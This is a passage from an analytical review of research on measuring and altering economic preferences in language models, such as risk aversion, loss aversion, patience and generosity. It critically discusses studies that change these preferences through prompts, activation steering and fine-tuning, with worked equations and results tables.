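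The economists Armin Falk and James Heckman replied in 2009 that results from one field setting may not hold in another either, and that laboratories offer control that field data lack. Colin Camerer replied in 2011 that laboratory results often do carry over when researchers match the two settings closely. Levitt and List had already conceded that researchers cannot simply extend a study of sumo wrestlers or card traders to the rest of the economy. They proposed using a theory of how the settings differ, and combining laboratory and field experiments.

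Abels and colleagues did not give their fifteen tests and three games to people, which makes it harder to treat the gap between tests and games as a peculiarity of language models. People might also have been generous in simple divisions of money and more selfish in a complicated game against a scripted partner. A sample of people playing the same games would be the most useful addition to the study.

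Some of Levitt and List's concerns apply to models in a different form. Researchers choose which models to test, whereas human subjects volunteer. A model may also recognise an experiment from the wording and answer as its training rewards, even though it has no reputation among neighbours. Field experiments are easier to run on models than on card dealers, because a researcher can give the same model an ordinary task hundreds of times without mentioning an experiment.

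### From choosing an outcome to working for it

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried something close to this. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94 per cent of the rest.

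The models then entered writing competitions with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. According to each prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In half the prompts, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other half from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

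| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when a prompt asked them to, and the judges detected the difference, so neither a lack of spare ability nor insensitive judges can explain the result. Promises of harmful outcomes made the texts worse, so the models were not overlooking the promised outcomes. A companion article, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that even promising to save 1,000 lives did not improve the writing compared with promising nothing.

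Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. This is convincing for the kinds of outcomes and tasks they tested, but training could also explain the result. Developers train models to be helpful to everyone, and a writing assistant ought to do equally good work whether the sponsor supports pandas or a policy the assistant ranks lower. A model could follow that rule and still prefer one outcome when choosing between them directly. The effect of harmful outcomes may likewise come from safety training, which teaches models not to assist with harm.

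One reader of the companion article objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the models rarely mentioned suspecting this in their written reasoning, and that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same setting. Another reader asked for a human comparison, which the study lacks. People may not write much better for a cause they prefer either, especially if they have a small chance of winning.

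Preferences seem to have more influence when the later task is itself a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice on donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted utility function may therefore predict what an agent will recommend better than how hard it will work.

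## Changing a measured bias by prompting, steering and training

Once researchers can fit a parameter to a model's choices, they can prompt, steer or train the model, repeat the questions and measure how far the parameter moves. Changes in the other parameters reveal side effects. An instruction meant to remove loss aversion should bring λ down to about 1 and leave the curvature for gains, *a*, unchanged. A simple gambling rate would not distinguish the two. When Wang and colleagues compared OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the gambling rate rose, but the risk-aversion parameter did not change significantly. Loss aversion fell, and GPT-4.1 had a stronger tendency to gamble whenever it could win something, whatever the amounts.

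Changing the prompt is the easiest intervention. Steering changes the model's internal activations while it answers, and fine-tuning changes its weights.

### Instructions, examples and ages

Ross and colleagues tried to change the choices of GPT-4, in its June 2023 version, in their gambling game, using ten runs per gamble instead of 100. They told the model to be risk-averse, not to be risk-averse or to seek risk, and gave it similar instructions about loss aversion. The fitted value function hardly changed for gains. For losses it moved in the wrong direction, because GPT-4 became more cautious when told not to be risk-averse. Asking the model to reason step by step also made little difference. This is not very surprising, since their standard prompt already stated the expected value of each gamble and left the model little to work out.

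A single worked example did change GPT-4's choices. After one example of a gamble with gains, answered as a risk-averse player would, the model became more risk-averse. Similarly, an example with losses made it more loss-averse. Ross and colleagues varied the order of the seven sure amounts so that the model could not copy the pattern. When they gave one example of each kind together, GPT-4 confused the two, and the effect weakened or disappeared.

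An example can specify an amount, which the word "risk-averse" does not. If the player in the example takes a sure 40 dollars over an even chance of 100 but turns down a sure 30, her certainty equivalent lies between 30 and 40. The word alone fits any figure below 50. But both successful examples made GPT-4 more averse to something, so they are evidence that a prompt can add a bias and much weaker evidence that it can remove one. Ross and colleagues also measure loss aversion with choices among losses. The loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out of such choices, so their example may have changed the curvature for losses, *b*, instead.

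They also compared role-play with advice. GPT-4 became less loss-averse when it played a teenager and slightly less loss-averse when it played a senior citizen, and its risk aversion didn't change in either case. When it gave advice, it suggested that senior citizens be less loss-averse than teenagers or middle-aged people, which is odd because senior citizens have less time to earn back a loss. These details don't deserve much weight, because each gamble was run only ten times and λ is doubtful. The gap between role-play and advice deserves more, because a larger one appears in the dictator game, where several models kept nearly everything as advisers and gave away almost half as players. A prompt that corrects a bias in role-play therefore needs a separate test in the role the model will actually have.

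### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues added one sentence before their sixteen questions, telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over their twelve models from 2023 and 2024, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and by 3.3 points on beliefs, though the rise on beliefs was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Telling the models that they were real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points and had no significant effect on beliefs. The large models gave human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions, so a four-point rise in rational answers leaves most of the bias in place.

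Bini and colleagues think the sentence works partly by making models more analytical. With it, the models labelled their reasoning as analytical 11.4 percentage points more often, and answers with that label were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 points, about the size of the whole effect. But the answer format puts the label after the choice, so the models can't have used the label to make the choice. The sentence may just as well have changed the choice and the label separately.

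They then added more help, and tested it on the three questions about prospect theory. One version spelled out a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of wealth, give each a utility with a concave function, weight the utilities by their probabilities and add them up. It did not reduce the biases. One reason may be that the procedure doesn't determine an answer. Take an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100, and let utility be the logarithm of wealth *W*. The gamble is worth taking if

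$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(W+110) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(W-100) > \ln W$$

which simplifies to *W* > 1,100. Someone with 50,000 dollars should accept and someone with 500 should refuse. A model that doesn't know the investor's wealth has to invent it, along with the function, and can defend either choice.

The other version contained a summary of prospect theory and ended with a warning that a rational investor should avoid the mistakes it describes. Compared with the single sentence, it lowered rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. A simpler possibility is that describing what people choose makes a model more likely to choose the same, despite the warning. The summary, which GPT-4o wrote, also contains a mistake relevant to one of the three test questions, which is about buying lottery tickets and insurance.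 It attributes buying insurance to underweighting moderate and high probabilities, whereas Kahneman and Tversky attribute it to overweighting small ones.

### Hiding the game, or describing a person

Cook and colleagues kept the payoffs of the dictator game but changed the story. In one version, a currency trader holds a position worth 100,000 dollars and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount *p*. The trader gets (1 − *p*) × 100,000 if the buyer accepts and the full 100,000 if the buyer refuses, so a discount of zero is best for the trader, just as an offer of zero is best for the dictator. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions, and offers generally became more self-interested as the story became more anonymous and less like a division of money.

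Cook and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that the disguise works at least partly by leading the models away from the academic literature on such games. This matters to anyone who takes equal splits as a sign of generosity. But the new story changes who the recipient is as well as how familiar the game looks, and few people would give a bank a discount for nothing, even if they readily share money with a stranger. It would therefore be a stretch to say that the disguise removes a bias.

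Descriptions of people had much less effect. Cook and colleagues drew 60 characters from a synthetic dataset that resembles the US population, with details such as age, occupation and city, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between the characters explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6 per cent in any other model's. Gemma 3 offered nothing unless it was given a character, and it offered less when the character had studied business, education or a technical subject. Even for this model, moving the same description between the system prompt and the user prompt changed the average offer by about 18 per cent of the pot. In the job-search task, the characters had almost no effect on any model.

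The persona changed the model's justification but not its offer. As an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45 per cent and defended the figure in an accountant's language. An accountant's biography doesn't settle how much she would give a stranger, so the persona gave no clear basis for a different offer. Abels and colleagues wrote personas that stated priorities outright, and the fitted weights closely matched those instructions.

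### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can steer only open-weight models.

To find out what to change, researchers write pairs of texts that differ in one idea, such as the same game for a generous and for a selfish player. They run the model on both, record the activations at a chosen layer and subtract one set from the other. Averaged over many pairs, the difference is a direction *d*. In a new task they replace the activations *h* by

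$$h' = h + \eta\, d$$

where η sets the strength, and a negative η pushes the other way. With two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the generous texts average (3, 1) and the selfish ones (1, 2). Then *d* is (2, −1), and adding half of it turns an activation of (2, 2) into (3, 1.5).

Cook and colleagues used pairs that contrasted "a rationally optimizing agent" with "a fair and equitable agent", all from the currency story. The resulting direction also worked in the ordinary dictator game, where steering towards self-interest moved offers towards zero and steering towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers, but only at extreme steering strengths. The shifts were slight in the currency story itself, probably because it already encourages self-interest so strongly.

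Patience was harder to change. Cook and colleagues built one steering direction for patience and another for risk tolerance, and tried to change the discount factor δ that they inferred from the job search. Steering moved Phi 4's δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. The standard version of the task has one offer a day, so even a δ of 0.85 means that a dollar a week away is worth only 32 cents today. That is too impatient to be a plausible time preference, so the steering probably changed how readily Phi 4 accepts an offer, and the formula converted that change into an unrealistic discount factor.

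### What a "generous" direction changes

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Without a persona, the model gave away 46 per cent in the dictator game. Adding the single word "generous" to the prompt raised this to 49 per cent, and adding "selfish" lowered it to 22 per cent. The researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They kept 2,048 features that differed consistently between generous and selfish prompts across nine wordings.

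Then they ran the generous prompt and replaced some of its feature values with those from the selfish run. Replacing the values of 328 features that are more active in tasks with several steps of reasoning cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with 328 features chosen at random from those the researchers had not linked to either kind of task cut it by 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the chosen features help produce the gift rather than merely accompany it.

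Steering with a direction built from these features also changed the model's behaviour in other games. As investor in the trust game, the unsteered model sent 16.4 per cent of its money. Steering it towards generosity raised this to 43.2 per cent, and steering it towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The amount an investor sends can depend on both its preferences and how much it expects back, so we can't tell from this result which of these the steering changed.

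When the model played the responder in the ultimatum game, steering it towards generosity raised the smallest offer it would accept. A more generous responder should accept lower offers, since rejecting an offer costs the other player money too. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, a higher acceptance threshold means a higher envy parameter, α. The steering direction therefore looks more like a preference for equal splits than like altruism, and using it to make a negotiating agent kinder would also make the agent reject more deals.

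The direction may instead just make the model write larger numbers. The researchers checked this with three well-known trick questions that have numerical answers, and steering hardly changed the results. But if a model is confident of the right answer to a famous puzzle, its answer would be hard to change anyway. A much stricter check would use a question with no correct answer, where the generous reply is the smaller number.

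### Steering patience

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, looked for a direction for time in the activations of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off. Their training examples were not about money. One question asked what to consider in planning an initiative, with "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" as the short-term answer and "What position we want in 10 years" as the long-term one. Across 400 such questions, they subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from those for the long-term answers.

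They then asked the model, as a user would, whether to take one sum now or a larger one later, with delays from an hour to ten years. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent between the two. The table gives the results for one layer, with the multiple averaged over all delays.

| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple | Answers that chose the later sum |
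|---|---|---|
| Strongly short-term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Strongly long-term | 1.12 | 80% |

When the delay was ten years, the model under the strongest short-term steering always took the immediate money, even when waiting would have paid a hundred times as much. Under the strongest long-term steering, it would wait for about 1.8 times the immediate sum or a little less, an interest rate of roughly 6 per cent a year. The multiples needed to make the model wait therefore differ by a factor of more than 56. The sums tested were widely spaced, so the 6 per cent rate is approximate, but it is close to the rate other models use when they give financial advice without steering.

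A random direction of the same size produced smaller changes with no consistent sign, so the effect depends on the direction. It is less certain what the direction represents. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention. In one of their examples, the short-term reply to a system failure is to contain the damage and the long-term reply is to redesign the architecture. Steering towards the second kind of reply may make a model sound more like a strategist, and recommend waiting only as a side effect.

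The strongest additions were also very large, between 36 and 63 per cent of the size of the activations. To check whether steering harmed the model's performance, Mráz and Shenk gave the steered model 180 travel-planning tasks and counted how many common-sense checks its itineraries passed. Moderate long-term steering improved the score, but short-term steering lowered it, as did long-term steering at the strength that most changed the model's choices about money.

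In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. At a steering strength of 50, they raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 77 per cent. At 60 the quality of the text declined, so the margin between a useful strength and a harmful one was narrow. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

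Their paper also describes an error that steering along this direction would not fix. The model chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years, for a purpose with a deadline between one and five years away. Only the first sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B picked the second in about half of the cases, depending largely on the option's position in the prompt. Making the model more patient would increase the error, while making it less patient would produce the right answer without getting the model to consider the deadline. Claude models, GPT-5.4 and a few other leading systems chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The competence tests that Ross and colleagues ran before fitting anything are just as necessary before trying to correct a bias.

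### Fine-tuning to a chosen risk attitude

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the effect persists without a prompt. Buchanan and Foster used it to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen value of ρ, the risk-aversion parameter in their portfolio experiment. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far the logit of "A" should exceed that of "B" for an investor with that ρ. They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between this target and its actual logit gap. Afterwards, they measured ρ again on pairs the model had not seen.

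The last column of the table expresses the numbers as the expected return an investor would need from a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20 per cent to find it as attractive as one with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Target ρ | Measured ρ | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 0.91 | 8.1% |
| Moderately risk-averse | 0.45 | 0.456 | 6.4% |
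| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.01 | 0.0087 | 5.0% |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors neither does. The first interval runs from about 0.453 to 0.459, and the second from about 0.0081 to 0.0093. The mistake hardly matters in practice, because the difference between 0.45 and 0.456 changes the required return by about 0.02 percentage points. All the prompts in this section are far less precise than that.

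Fine-tuning also made the model treat two identical portfolios almost identically, raising its reflexivity score from 0.84 to about 0.99. Some of the other consistency scores rose and others fell. In the moderately risk-averse version, the score for independence of irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the score for transitivity from 0.99 to 0.96.

Both targets are lower than the model's initial risk aversion, so the experiment doesn't show whether making a model more cautious is equally easy. A larger gap is that the fine-tuned model was tested on new portfolios but not in new situations. Before fine-tuning, presenting the same numbers as a compact list was enough to make this model almost risk-neutral. If the fine-tuned ρ stayed at 0.45 under that change, it would be much more convincing as a risk attitude. A question about insurance would be an even harder test. Buchanan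 and Foster leave open whether the preference lasts when the model reasons at length or is asked about something other than portfolios.

### What ordinary training does to the biases

Developers can unintentionally change a model's attitude to risk when they fine-tune it for other qualities. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, compared an untuned version of the Mistral model with versions fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful or honest. The untuned version gave mostly risk-loving answers. All of the harmless version's answers were risk-neutral, as were nearly all of the helpful version's. The honest version gave mostly risk-neutral and risk-averse answers, with a few risk-loving ones. A version trained for all three qualities was also more conservative than the untuned one.

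Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as growing caution. The harmless version was more cautious than the original model, but it only reached the expected-value benchmark and showed no risk aversion. Their experiment is valuable because all the versions come from the same original model, unlike in comparisons between released models.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human-like. In this kind of training, people judge a model's answers and the developer reinforces the ones they like, so people who dislike losses might well favour answers that avoid them. Bini and colleagues did not test the idea, and the evidence from other studies is mostly against it. Wang and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis about OpenAI's models, but GPT-4.1 showed low loss aversion, which counts against it. The models that Ouyang and colleagues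 tuned also did not end up with the human mix of caution and gambling.

The most direct evidence comes from the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 that Ge and colleagues examined, where the training stages after imitation made no systematic difference. This result covers only one family of models and one kind of gamble. Putting Bini and colleagues' sixteen questions to a model before and after the feedback stage would be more informative than comparing more finished models.

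The case that human feedback causes models to favour equal splits is somewhat stronger. Cook and colleagues suspect that training to please users favours answers that look fair, and they cite work in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone was assessing it. They also guess that chat training makes models impatient, because users like quick, complete answers. Both explanations remain guesses, and the currency evidence suggests that familiarity with the published games also explains part of the fairness.

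### Choosing what to aim for

Whether an intervention improves a model depends on the target behaviour. Maximising expected money is the easiest target to define, and it is close to right for small, repeated gambles because gains and losses average out. It is a poor target when a single loss can hurt the person. Someone with 500 dollars who refuses an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100 isn't making an error, and her software shouldn't try to correct her.

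Matching the typical human is a sensible goal only for a model that stands in for human subjects. If a model used to give advice had the parameters of Tversky and Kahneman's median student, it would overrate small chances of a gain and so give poor advice about them.

That leaves the user's own preferences, which is the target Buchanan and Foster argue for. An instruction never covers every trade-off, and whatever it leaves open, the model's default decides. If millions of users rely on the same default, it also begins to affect how whole markets allocate money. Their method makes the user's attitude easy to write down. Suppose she is indifferent between a return of 5 per cent with a deviation of 10 per cent and a return of 7 per cent with a deviation of 20 per cent. Then

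$$\rho = \frac{0.07 - 0.05}{(0.07^2 + 0.20^2) - (0.05^2 + 0.10^2)} \approx 0.62$$

and the developer can train towards 0.62. One answer would be too noisy to rely on, but a dozen might do.

But her answers also contain her biases. If she takes the certain option when a question mentions gains and gambles when it mentions losses, a model fitted to her choices will learn to do the same. An adviser should copy the parameters that describe what she wants or can afford, such as curvature, which depends partly on her wealth, and her discount rate, which depends partly on what she pays to borrow. It should correct distorted probabilities, because she would presumably want to know if she was treating a 5 per cent chance as larger or smaller than it is. Loss aversion is harder to classify, since a loss may really hurt her more than an equal gain pleases her, and economists disagree about whether to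 call that a preference or a mistake.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat giving a model the right attitude to time as an alignment problem. In high-stakes settings, they propose monitoring the model's activations and intervening if these drift. For everyday advice, prompting is a simpler option. GPT-4 in 2023 could barely act on the words "risk-averse", but the 2024 and 2025 models that Fish and colleagues tested were good at applying an interest rate stated in the prompt. If the prompt includes the user's interest rate, her savings and the date she needs the money, a newer model may not need steering.
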